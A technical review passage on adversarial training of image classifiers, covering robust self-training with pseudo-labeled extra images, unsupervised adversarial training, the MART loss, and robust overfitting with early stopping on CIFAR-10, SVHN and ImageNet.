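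At the values in the example, however, the limit is at most about 0.57 n₀, because log d is at least 13.8, so it does not rule out a better rule that becomes robust from n₀ labels. With ε at 0.25 and n₀ at 1, the limit exceeds n₀ only when d is above about 3.8 million. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the theorem gives a reason to try more data on images but does not predict how much they need.

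### Why guessed labels are enough in the model

Self-training uses the labeled examples to build a first classifier, which then assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabeled examples. The final classifier, θ, is the average of the unlabeled examples, each multiplied by its pseudo-label. A correct pseudo-label contributes μ to this average and a wrong one contributes −μ, so errors shorten θ but don't change its direction. The prediction is the sign of θ·x, which depends only on the direction of θ, and the noise averages out as the number of examples grows.

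Labeling errors modestly increase the number of examples needed. In the worked example, the first classifier labels about 84% of the inputs correctly, which leaves 68% of the signal. The noise must then shrink in proportion, which takes 1/0.68², or about 2.2, times as many examples. Carmon and colleagues' sufficient number of unlabeled examples is 72 times the sufficient number of labeled ones because their proof allows for as little as a sixth of the signal and uses a loose bound on the noise.

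If only a fraction α of the unlabeled examples are relevant, the number that suffices grows by a factor of 1/α². With half of them relevant, the 18,000 n₀ in the table become 72,000 n₀. Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result for a setting where a single labeled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Adding a number of unlabeled examples proportional to ε²√d then gives 99% robustness as well.

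### The three steps of RST

For images, Carmon and colleagues kept this scheme but used a different kind of training at each end:

1. Train a network on the labeled images in the ordinary way, without an attack.
2. Let this network label all the extra images, and keep these pseudo-labels fixed.
3. Train a new network from scratch with the TRADES loss on both sets, with a weight w on the extra images:

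$$\min_\theta \;\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{TRADES}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) + w\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde n} L_{\text{TRADES}}(\theta, \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j).$$

The first network only labels clean images, so it needs to be accurate but not robust, and ordinary training gives the best accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this network was a WRN-28-10 that classified 96.0% of the test images correctly.

The final network was also a WRN-28-10, with the TRADES weight β set to 6. Carmon and colleagues had 50,000 labeled images and 500,000 extra ones, and they put 128 of each in every batch, which amounts to w = 0.1. The 39,000 training steps used each labeled image about 100 times and each extra image about 10 times.

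RST uses the pseudo-labels only in the clean cross-entropy. Carmon and colleagues also tried leaving them out and applying only the stability penalty to the extra images, much as Zhang and colleagues had suggested. This gave 56.5% test robustness and 83.2% clean accuracy, compared with 62.5% and 89.7% for RST with the same network and images. Carmon and colleagues suspected that the accurate, fixed labels give the network a direct signal that its own less accurate predictions cannot replace.

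### Where the 500,000 images came from

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of 79.3 million images that its creators collected by entering nouns into image search engines. The other images have the same size and style, but most show things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the search words are poor labels. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a network to select images, with the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh for everything else. For the eleventh class, they used a million random images whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10.

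Before selecting pictures, they removed every near-duplicate of a CIFAR-10 test image, which left 65.8 million. For each of the ten classes, they took the 50,000 pictures that the selection network assigned to it most confidently. They estimated that 90% to 95% of the selected pictures were relevant, though many of those selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal. The added pictures were unlabeled, but the network that selected them had been trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels.

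The source of these pictures, 80 Million Tiny Images, is no longer available. In mid-2020 its creators took it offline and asked researchers to delete their copies because it contained racist and sexist labels and pornographic pictures, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. A Science Foundation Ireland news release, *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), credits a study by the doctoral student Abeba Birhane with bringing about the withdrawal. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), the creators said the collection was too large and its pictures too small for manual inspection to fix the problem reliably. Anyone who honors the deletion request can no longer repeat the selection from the beginning. Later work often used generated images instead.

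### Results on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues compared RST with the TRADES model that Zhang and colleagues had released. They tuned a PGD attack to lower their own model's accuracy as much as possible, which led them to use 40 steps and five random restarts, and then ran that attack on both models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, as in the TRADES paper | Tuned PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, released model | 84.9% | 56.6% | 55.4% |
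| RST | 89.7% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, same extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% | 0% |

RST was 7.1 points more robust than TRADES and 4.8 points more accurate on clean images. Three training runs differed by only a few tenths of a point. The last row shows that the extra images do not improve robustness without a robust loss. Under a different attack, by Carlini and Wagner, both robust models were about 65% accurate on 1,000 test images. That attack was evidently weaker, particularly against TRADES, so the tie is weak evidence of their true robustness.

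The boundary error, estimated as clean accuracy minus test robustness, fell only from 29.5 to 27.2 points. About two thirds of the gain in robustness therefore came from classifying more clean images correctly, and one third from more stable predictions. Raising β in TRADES, by contrast, had made predictions more stable but lowered clean accuracy.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, offer an explanation for the higher clean accuracy. In their toy problem, almost all inputs are whole numbers. The correct output for a whole number is the number itself, and points just beside it share that output. The true function is therefore a staircase, but a straight line fits nearly all the data. Ordinary training finds the line from a few examples. Robust training must fit a flat step around each example, and the resulting curve is inaccurate at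 whole numbers outside the training set. Adding more inputs removes this disadvantage, and the straight line can supply their labels. In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, they likewise found that AT reduced clean accuracy less as the subsets grew.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves that in linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabeled inputs, the clean error of RST never exceeds that of the ordinary model that supplied the labels, and its robust error equals its clean error. Neural networks fall far short of this. On CIFAR-10, RST was still 6 points less accurate on clean images than the network that supplied its labels, and its accuracy dropped by another 27 points under attack.

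### SVHN: extra images with and without their labels

SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, allowed a cleaner test because its 531,000 extra training images have true labels, which researchers can hide to treat the images as unlabeled. Carmon and colleagues trained a smaller network, WRN-16-8, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. At the usual 8/255, training gave weak and inconsistent results, and the attack still produced new errors after 1,000 steps.

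| Training images | Clean accuracy | Test robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labeled, 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labeled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels gained almost 11 points, and replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels gained only another 0.4. But the pseudo-labels were wrong for just 1.6% of these images, which are easier than the test images, so the replacement changed few labels.

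Carmon and colleagues also tested a variant that trains on random noise instead of attacks and classifies each image by a vote over many noisy copies. The margin of the vote guarantees, up to a small statistical error, that no attack within a certain distance can change the answer. On SVHN, the extra images raised this guaranteed accuracy by 4 to 5 points, and using their true labels again added less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, accuracy guaranteed against small changes of up to 2/255 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%.

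### How many images, and how relevant

With 100,000 of the extra CIFAR-10 images, RST achieved about half the gain it had with all 500,000. With 40,000, it did worse than the released TRADES model, probably because the training settings did not suit such a small addition. Carmon and colleagues had not tuned the settings for each amount and declined to extrapolate, though they thought the benefit leveled off near 500,000 images for their network and computing budget.

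To test how much the relevance of the extra images mattered, they replaced some of them with random pictures from the same collection and trained a smaller network, WRN-40-2. The gain in test robustness grew with the share of relevant images, from negligible at zero to noticeable at one half and nearly full at about 80%. Using only irrelevant images did not lower robustness, although it did in the variant with random noise.

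The number of true labels mattered less. When Carmon and colleagues kept only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels and pseudo-labeled the remaining images, RST was slightly more robust than the TRADES model trained with all 50,000. With 2,000 labels, it was only about 2 points less robust than that model. Both results somewhat overstate how well the method works with few labels, because the selection network had used all of them.

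### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues tested three ways of using unlabeled images. The first applies only a stability penalty to them, with the network's current prediction on the clean image as the target. The second gives them fixed pseudo-labels from an ordinary network and trains on them with AT, so it is RST with a different loss. The third, UAT++, adds the two losses and worked best.

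Their main experiment split the CIFAR-10 training set into labeled and unlabeled images, so both came from the same source. All figures are test robustness under a 20-step attack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN.

| Data set | Few labels only | The same plus unlabeled images | All labels known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (4,000 labels, 32,000 unlabeled) | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
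| SVHN (1,000 labels, 60,000 unlabeled) | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

By these figures, adding unlabeled images gave 94% of the gain from adding labeled ones on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. In a separate test, Uesato and colleagues varied the error rate of the labeling network between 7% and 48%. Robustness hardly changed at error rates up to 23%, and even at 48% it was 6.3 points higher than without unlabeled images. They inferred that the extra images mainly improve the network's stability, and that wrong labels do little to prevent this.

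They then added pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images to the full CIFAR-10 training set. They used both the 20-step attack and a much stronger attack, MultiTargeted, which attacks toward each wrong class separately, with 200 steps and 20 restarts per class.

| Model | Extra images | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 34 layers | 0 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
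| UAT++, 34 layers | 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++, 34 layers | 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++, 106 layers | 200,000 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

At 34 layers, the advantage from 200,000 extra images shrank from 5.1 points under the weaker attack to 0.8 under the stronger one. Clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points, so there was no gain in stability under the stronger attack. The UAT++ network was also narrower than the TRADES one, which may have lowered its accuracy. With 106 layers, the gain under MultiTargeted was 3.7 points, but that comparison combines the effects of extra data and a much deeper network.

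Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images made the 34-layer network worse on every measure. Uesato and colleagues blamed the larger share of unsuitable images. They had selected images by search word and by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and repeated images in classes that had too few. Carmon and colleagues, whose selection network was trained to reject images outside the CIFAR-10 classes, used 500,000 images without such a decline. The two groups' best models were about a point apart under the weaker attack. The groups used different selection methods, losses, batch sizes and networks, so the comparison doesn't establish which loss is better.

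### What the comparison with TRADES mixes

RST keeps the TRADES loss and changes the data, but the two models in Carmon and colleagues' main comparison also differ in size and training settings. The released TRADES model is a WRN-34-10, which is larger than RST's WRN-28-10. RST used batches of 256 images instead of 128 and lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps.

Carmon and colleagues therefore also trained the smaller network without extra images. With RST's settings it reached only 50.8% under the tuned attack, or 47.5% in another of their experiments. It did somewhat better with Zhang and colleagues' settings. Both runs showed robust overfitting, and test robustness fell while clean accuracy kept rising. In the run with Zhang and colleagues' settings, the checkpoint with the highest validation robustness reached 54.1%.

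RST gains 8.4 points over this early-stopped TRADES model on the same network. It gains 12 to 15 points over the model trained with RST's own settings, but early stopping that model would have narrowed the gap. RST did not decline late in training and needed no early stopping. So neither the network nor the choice of checkpoint explains its advantage, although no pair of runs isolates the effect of the data with everything else tuned equally well. The same images also improved plain AT, so the benefit is not specific to the TRADES loss.

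Altering the existing images more heavily did not work as well as adding new ones. Carmon and colleagues added Cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training image, to the 47.5% run and reached 51.2%. AutoAugment, a learned mix of distortions, gave 47.4%.

### Which training images count toward the gap

RST trains on 500,000 extra images as well as the 50,000 labeled ones, so its robust generalization gap, unlike that of a method trained only on the labeled images, depends on which training images are counted. As an invented example, suppose the network withstands the attack on 80% of the labeled images and on 70% of the extra ones, measured against their pseudo-labels. Its training robustness is then 80% on the labeled images but 70.9% on the whole training set, because ten of every eleven images are extra. With 62.5% test robustness, the gap is 17.5 points if only the labeled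 images are counted and 8.4 points if all of them are.

Robustness on the extra images could be higher or lower than on the labeled ones. Training uses each extra image a tenth as often as a labeled one, and some pseudo-labels are wrong, which should lower it. But the selection favored images that are easy for a network to classify, which should raise it. The extra images also come from a somewhat different distribution than the test images, so a gap measured with them reflects both a failure to generalize and the difference in distribution. A comparison of RST with TRADES or AT should measure training robustness on the same 50,000 labeled images for all of them.

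Carmon and colleagues report test robustness but not training robustness for RST, so we can't tell how much of its gain came from a better fit and how much from a smaller generalization gap. Uesato and colleagues report that pseudo-labels with AT reached almost 100% training robustness by the end of training, while UAT++ on the same schedule stayed below 80% but did better on test images, so its gap must have been considerably smaller. Both methods used the same unlabeled images, so the difference came from the stability penalty that UAT++ adds.

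## MART, 2019 to 2020: more weight on misclassified examples

TRADES applies the same stability penalty to every training image, whether or not the network classifies the clean image correctly. The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that the network was correct before the attack, so it does not cover images that the network already gets wrong. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) examined whether robust training should treat these images differently. The paper's method, misclassification aware adversarial training (MART), penalizes unstable predictions more when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

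### The motivating experiment

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with AT, using PGD-10. The network classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They set apart the 13% it got wrong, about 6,500 images, and an equal number it got right. They then retrained the same network several times, changing how training treated one of these two sets in each run, and measured test robustness under PGD-20. The table gives the effect of each change compared with ordinary AT. The paper plots these results as curves, without exact figures.

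| Change in training | On misclassified images | On correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack on these images | Large drop | Slight drop |
| FGSM instead of PGD-10 | Almost no change | Some drop |
| KL penalty added to the loss | Large gain | Smaller gain |

Misclassified images evidently need some attack in training, but a weak one is enough. The loss used on them matters much more than the strength of the attack. MART therefore keeps the PGD attack for all images and changes only the loss. An older method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), trains on misclassified images without perturbing them. This experiment suggests that is a mistake.

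### From error counts to a loss

Let f(x) be the class that the network chooses and x̂ the attacked version of x. Wang and colleagues started from an error count, averaged over the training images:

$$\mathbf{1}\{f(\hat x) \neq y\} + \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq f(\hat x)\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary robust error. The product after it adds one for every misclassified image whose answer changes under attack. Correctly classified images don't need this addition, because a changed answer is already a robust error. Wang and colleagues argued that minimizing the robust error directly may be too hard for misclassified images, since the network fails on them even without an attack.

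But this count gives little reason to expect more robustness. A misclassified clean image already counts as a robust error, so the added product can only show whether an attack changes one wrong class to another. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the product is always zero. The case for MART therefore rests on its experiments. Yang, Kong and Kim (*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, 2022) also point out that MART lacks the kind of theoretical explanation that TRADES has.

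Training needs a smooth replacement for each of the three indicators. For the robust error, Wang and colleagues used a boosted cross-entropy on the attacked prediction q:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(q, y) = -\log q_y - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \neq y} q_k\right).$$

The added margin term depends on the probability of the most likely wrong class. If the correct class has a probability of 0.4 and one wrong class has the other 0.6, the margin term is −ln 0.4 = 0.916. If two wrong classes have 0.3 each instead, the network's answer is correct and the term is only −ln 0.7 = 0.357. With two classes, the margin term equals the cross-entropy, so the boosted loss is exactly twice the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues chose the boosted loss because classifying attacked images requires a stronger classifier, and they noted that other boosted losses might work as well.

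The KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions replaces the indicator for a changed answer. The indicator for a misclassified image becomes a weight, one minus the clean probability of the correct class. The whole loss is

$$L_{\text{MART}}(\theta, x, y) = \mathrm{BCE}(p(\hat x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\right)\left(1 - p_y(x)\right).$$

The weight changes gradually, and a correct prediction can get more weight than a wrong one. If the first class is the true one, a prediction of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is correct and has a weight of 0.6, while a prediction of (0.45, 0.5, 0.05) is wrong and has a weight of 0.55.

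### A worked example

The table shows the MART loss with λ = 6 for two images whose correct class is the first. The network classifies the first image correctly before the attack but not after it, predicting (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the clean image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for the attacked one, as in the TRADES example. It misclassifies the second image even before the attack, predicting (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for the clean image and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) for the attacked one. The last row gives the TRADES loss for the same predictions.

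| Part of the loss | Correct clean prediction | Wrong clean prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, attacked | 0.916 | 2.996 |
| Margin term | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| KL divergence | 0.208 | 0.171 |
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 × weight × divergence | 0.375 | 0.819 |
| MART, total | 1.985 | 6.117 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1.608 | 2.633 |

The misclassified image has the smaller divergence but more than twice the penalty, though this is still below the 1.024 that TRADES would apply. Since the weight never exceeds 1, MART with λ = β penalizes instability less than TRADES does on every image, and least on those the network confidently classifies correctly.

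Most of MART's loss on the misclassified image comes from the boosted cross-entropy, which has no special weight for misclassified images. The boosted cross-entropy also contributes most of the derivative with respect to the attacked score of the correct class, −1.4 compared with −0.72 from the penalty.

### Differences from TRADES in training

TRADES trains the clean prediction to match the label and the attacked prediction to match the clean prediction. MART trains the attacked prediction to match the label, as AT does, and adds the stability penalty. It has no cross-entropy on clean images, but the weight partly compensates, because raising the clean probability of the correct class lowers the penalty. For the correctly classified image in the example, the divergence contributes a derivative of +0.44 with respect to the clean score of the correct class, which lowers that score, and the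 weight contributes −0.26. The sum is +0.18, compared with about +1.2 for TRADES at β = 6, so MART's penalty reduces confidence on this clean image much less.

TRADES searches for the image that maximizes the divergence, while MART uses the AT attack, which starts from a random point and takes ten steps, each a quarter of the budget. MART then uses the resulting image in both parts of its loss.

### Original results

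Wang and colleagues first compared ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under a budget of 8/255. They included AT, TRADES and MMA, as well as Dynamic, their own earlier method, which controls how fully the attack converges during training. CW stands for PGD with the Carlini and Wagner loss, and the last column gives an estimate of the boundary error under PGD-20.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW | Clean minus PGD-20 (points) |
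|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.44% | 47.55% | 45.98% | 36.89 |
| MMA | 84.76% | 48.33% | 45.77% | 36.43 |
| Dynamic | 83.33% | 49.40% | 46.94% | 33.93 |
| TRADES, β = 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 48.29% | 32.65 |
| MART, λ = 5 | 83.07% | 55.57% | 54.87% | 27.50 |

MART was 5.3 points more robust than TRADES under PGD-20, with almost the same clean accuracy, so nearly the whole gain came from more stable predictions. The comparison used a β of 4 for TRADES, while Zhang and colleagues used 6 for their most robust model. The lower value probably reduced TRADES's robustness only slightly, since Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 hardly became more robust when β rose from 4 to 5.

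On MNIST, MART's lead over TRADES was only 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues suggested that the lead was larger on CIFAR-10 because it has more misclassified training images, which MART handles better. But MNIST also had much less error left to remove. MART cut the robust error of TRADES by 35% on MNIST, from 5.4% to 3.5%, and by only 11% on CIFAR-10, so the relative gain was larger on the data set with fewer misclassified images.

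Wang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, in which a network's gradients make attacks less effective, so the network looks more robust than it is. PGD caused more errors than FGSM, attacks computed on the network itself caused more than attacks computed on another network, and an attack that needs no gradients did no better than PGD. These checks did not rule out masking, since *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that MART tends to mask gradients moderately against weak attacks such as PGD-20.

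### Best and last checkpoints

For WRN-34-10, Wang and colleagues reported results for both the best and the last checkpoint. They wanted to avoid doubts about the comparison with TRADES, since they had built on its code and its published figures came from the best checkpoint. For PGD and CW, the best checkpoint came right after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 76. They selected the checkpoint with the highest test robustness during training, which slightly favors every method. They do not say which checkpoint they used for the ResNet-18 results.

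| Attack and checkpoint | AT | Dynamic | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.30% | 84.51% | 84.22% | 84.17% |
| PGD-20, best | 52.68% | 55.03% | 56.40% | 58.56% |
| PGD-20, last | 49.31% | 51.70% | 53.16% | 57.39% |
| PGD-100, best | 51.55% | 54.12% | 55.68% | 57.88% |
| PGD-100, last | 49.03% | 50.07% | 51.27% | 55.04% |
| CW, best | 50.73% | 51.34% | 51.98% | 54.58% |
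| CW, last | 48.47% | 49.27% | 51.12% | 54.53% |

The paper's text emphasizes the last checkpoints, where MART led AT by 8 points and TRADES by 4 under PGD-20. At the best checkpoints, the leads were 5.9 and 2.2 points. About half of MART's last-checkpoint lead over TRADES therefore came from losing less robustness late in training. MART resisted robust overfitting better than AT under PGD-20, falling by 1.2 points from best to last checkpoint while AT fell by 3.4. Under PGD-100, however, MART fell by 2.8 points and AT by 2.5.

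The clean accuracy and the FGSM accuracy (56.10%) in the AT column both match the figures in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper. Wang and colleagues probably took them from there, so they may not describe the AT network that Wang and colleagues attacked with PGD.

### Removing and replacing parts of the loss

Wang and colleagues trained more ResNet-18s with λ = 6, changing one part of the loss at a time to see which parts mattered.

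| Change | Effect on test robustness |
|---|---|
| No weight on the KL penalty | Lower throughout training |
| No KL penalty | Lower, with more overfitting after epoch 80 |
| Ordinary instead of boosted cross-entropy | Lower throughout training |
| Boosted cross-entropy on clean images | Severe overfitting late in training |
| Attack on the divergence, as in TRADES | No benefit |

The boosted cross-entropy and the weighted penalty both contribute to MART's robustness, so its lead over TRADES can't be credited to the extra weight on misclassified images alone. Wang and colleagues attributed the low robustness with ordinary cross-entropy to insufficient learning. That would mean boosting improves the fit to the training images, while the KL penalty keeps the robust generalization gap from growing. But their curves show only test robustness, so they can't separate the two effects.

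They also varied λ from 0.5 to 50. MART stayed more robust than TRADES across this range, and its robustness changed less.

### MART with unlabeled images

The semi-supervised version of MART follows the three steps of RST but replaces the TRADES loss with the MART loss. Wang and colleagues tested it against PGD-20 in the settings used by the two groups that had introduced unlabeled images.

| Method | WRN-34-8, 100,000 extra images: clean / PGD-20 | WRN-28-10, 500,000 extra images: clean / PGD-20 |
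|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 86.04% / 59.41% | 86.21% / 62.76% |
| RST | 88.24% / 59.60% | 89.70% / 63.10% |
| MART | 86.68% / 61.88% | 86.30% / 65.04% |

MART was about 2 points more robust than RST in both settings, but 1.6 and 3.4 points less accurate on clean images. It relies more on the pseudo-labels than RST does, because it uses them in the attack, the boosted cross-entropy and the weight. If the network is right and the pseudo-label is wrong, MART treats the image as misclassified and raises the penalty on it.

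Wang and colleagues released their two main CIFAR-10 networks and the network trained with 500,000 extra images, which let others test all three with stronger attacks.

### Are misclassified examples special?

The evidence supports extra regularization on hard images better than it supports a special role for misclassified ones. In the motivating experiment, the KL penalty also helped on correctly classified images. Many of those were probably easy, with predictions already so confident and stable that the penalty could improve them little. Comparing misclassified images with ones the network barely gets right would have better separated the effect of misclassification from that of difficulty.

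The ablations leave the same question open. In one, Wang and colleagues applied the weighted penalty to a growing share of the training images and saw robustness rise steadily, which they took as support for treating misclassified images differently. But they chose the images at random, so the result only shows that the penalty helps. Removing the weight is a more direct test, and it did lower robustness, but it also strengthened the penalty on every image, and they did not report retuning λ to compensate.

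Yang, Kong and Kim compared other ways of weighting the penalty. Their main method, ARoW, gives more weight to images with a low probability of the correct class under attack. A variant, CoW, uses the clean probability of the correct class as the weight, which reverses MART's weighting. The table shows the weights for the two images in the worked example.

| Method | Weight on the penalty | Correct clean prediction | Wrong clean prediction |
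|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 1 − clean probability | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| ARoW | 1 − attacked probability | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| CoW | Clean probability | 0.7 | 0.2 |

CoW is derived from an upper bound on robust error. Since boundary error counts only correctly classified images, a penalty meant to reduce it should concentrate on them. The proof of the bound assumes that the network's chosen class always has a probability above 1/2, which can be false with more than two classes. Replacing the factor of 2 in the bound with the number of classes fixes the proof without changing the weight.

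On WRN-34-10, CoW was 5.4 points more accurate than MART on clean images, 3 to 5 points more robust under three of four attacks, and about equally robust under the fourth. CoW also replaces the boosted cross-entropy with a cross-entropy on clean images, so the weight may not be the reason for these gains. ARoW and CoW are easier to compare because they share that clean loss and differ mainly in how they weight misclassified images. Their robustness differed by at most 0.4 points under three of the attacks and by 1.6 points under the fourth. The weight apparently had little effect on robustness there, although λ also differed slightly.

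Weighting examples by vulnerability helped somewhat. Without label smoothing, a technique that softens the training labels, ARoW's loss is the TRADES loss with a weighted penalty. Training with this loss gave robust accuracy 1.6 points higher than TRADES under PGD-20 and 0.7 points higher under AutoAttack. The images it emphasizes include many that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

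Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) questioned whether networks should fit the hardest images at all. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, they ranked CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack. AT on the 10,000 easiest images showed no robust overfitting, while AT on the 10,000 hardest failed and overfitted badly. When they trained on the full set, test robustness fell late in training, when the network began to fit the hard images.

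Their explanation gives the KL penalty a different role than Wang and colleagues do. For hard images, the clean and attacked predictions are usually both wrong, so the clean prediction is an easier target than the label. The penalty therefore reduces the pressure on the network to fit these labels, which agrees with the ablation in which it reduced late overfitting. MART's boosted cross-entropy increases that pressure. *A3T* (2022) instead alters misclassified images to lower their loss and so reduce their influence on the decision boundary.

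Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* that training a model to match its prediction on an attacked image to its prediction on the clean image may harm robustness when the clean image is misclassified. They alter the clean image to make the correct class more likely and use the prediction on that altered image as the target. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their method reached 54.6% accuracy under PGD and 85.0% on clean images, compared with 53.9% and 82.2% for MART. Their loss also lacks MART's margin term and weight, so the new target may not account for the whole difference.

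Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, removed the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images from training. Test robustness rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, although clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robustness to 49.7%. Wang and colleagues had kept their misclassified images in training without attacking them, and robustness had dropped sharply. Together, the two results suggest that this drop came from training on clean versions of hard images, not from the absence of their attacked versions. The experiments used different networks and measures of difficulty, so this is only a likely explanation.

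Lee and colleagues also tested what networks learn from the 5,000 hardest images. Networks trained on these images correctly classified up to 100% of them under attack, compared with none for networks trained without them. Giving the images random labels hardly changed test robustness. Fitting them therefore raises training robustness with little or no benefit on new images, which widens the robust generalization gap.

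## Early stopping, February 2020: plain adversarial training matches TRADES

Networks tend to fit the hardest training images late in adversarial training, when doing so no longer helps on new images. One remedy is to stop training before that point, without changing the loss. In February 2020, Rice and colleagues reported that plain adversarial training stopped early (AT-ES) was slightly more robust than TRADES against the same PGD attack. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all of newer methods' gains over AT.

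### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment by training a wide residual network with AT for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. They used PGD-10 with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. They started the learning rate, which scales each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. They reported robust test error, which is 100% minus test robustness.

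Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, the robust test error dipped to 43.2%. It then rose 8.2 points to end at 51.4%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This rise in test error as training loss falls is called robust overfitting. In ordinary training, the test loss usually keeps improving along with the training loss, so the common practice is to train for as long as possible.

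Clean test error did not reveal the decline, since it fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. Over the same period, the estimated boundary error, which is the share of test images the network classified correctly until they were attacked, rose from 29.3% to 38.0%.

A training log in the code repository *robust overfitting* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) shows both sides of the process for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with a single learning-rate cut, at epoch 60.

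| Epoch | Training robustness | Test robustness | Gap (points) | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59, before the cut | 46.0% | 47.2% | −1.2 | 73.4% |
| 60 | 52.3% | 51.7% | 0.6 | 79.8% |
| 64, best | 56.3% | 52.6% | 3.7 | 81.1% |
| 84 | 60.7% | 50.7% | 10.0 | 82.1% |
| 109, last | 63.9% | 48.1% | 15.8 | 83.3% |

At first, the smaller updates improved robustness on both training and test images. From epoch 64 on, training robustness rose another 7.6 points while test robustness fell 4.5, widening the gap by 12.1. The training figures are somewhat too low because the code records them during each epoch, while the weights are still changing, and on randomly cropped and flipped images. This probably explains the negative gap in the first row. Even so, the best checkpoint clearly has much lower training robustness than the last one.

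Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on FGSM examples resists only that weak attack. Testing with PGD on the training images is enough to detect catastrophic overfitting, but detecting robust overfitting requires held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that FGSM training could avoid catastrophic overfitting and still suffer from robust overfitting.

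### Other data sets and another norm

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on all four data sets they tried, the largest of which was ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs. They also tested a second limit on the attacker, which restricts the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the largest change to any one value. The table gives robust test errors.

| Data set | Maximum norm: best | Last | Euclidean norm: best | Last |
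|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The "best" figure is the lowest error in any single epoch, while the "last" figure is an average over the final five epochs, so some of each difference comes from picking the lowest of many noisy values. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm, where the final five errors had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. On ImageNet, the standard deviation under the same norm was 8.9 points, so the rise of 22.8 points is only approximate.

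For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training robust models that another group had released, instead of training from scratch. Under the maximum norm, with a budget of 4/255, the released model began with an error of 66.4%. More training first lowered this to 62.7% and then made it much worse. The released model had therefore not reached its best point, but it was as prone to robust overfitting as the others.

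On SVHN, the decline began before the first cut in the learning rate. The starting rate was 0.01, a tenth of the starting rate on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues suggest that this was already low enough for robust overfitting to begin. On this account, long training at a low rate causes the overfitting, and the cut only determines when that training starts.

### The comparison with TRADES

Rice and colleagues compared AT-ES with TRADES on what they describe as the same network, a WRN-28-10. But Zhang and colleagues described theirs as a WRN-34-10, and the code in *robust overfitting* also builds 34 layers. So the two networks were probably the same size, and the paper by Rice and colleagues misstates the depth.

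The first comparison used the PGD-20 attack from the TRADES paper, with steps of 0.003 and a maximum perturbation of 0.031. Early-stopped AT had a robust test error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues then used their own PGD-10 attack, which takes larger steps, and found about one percentage point more error. They also reran TRADES with its released code, training for longer.

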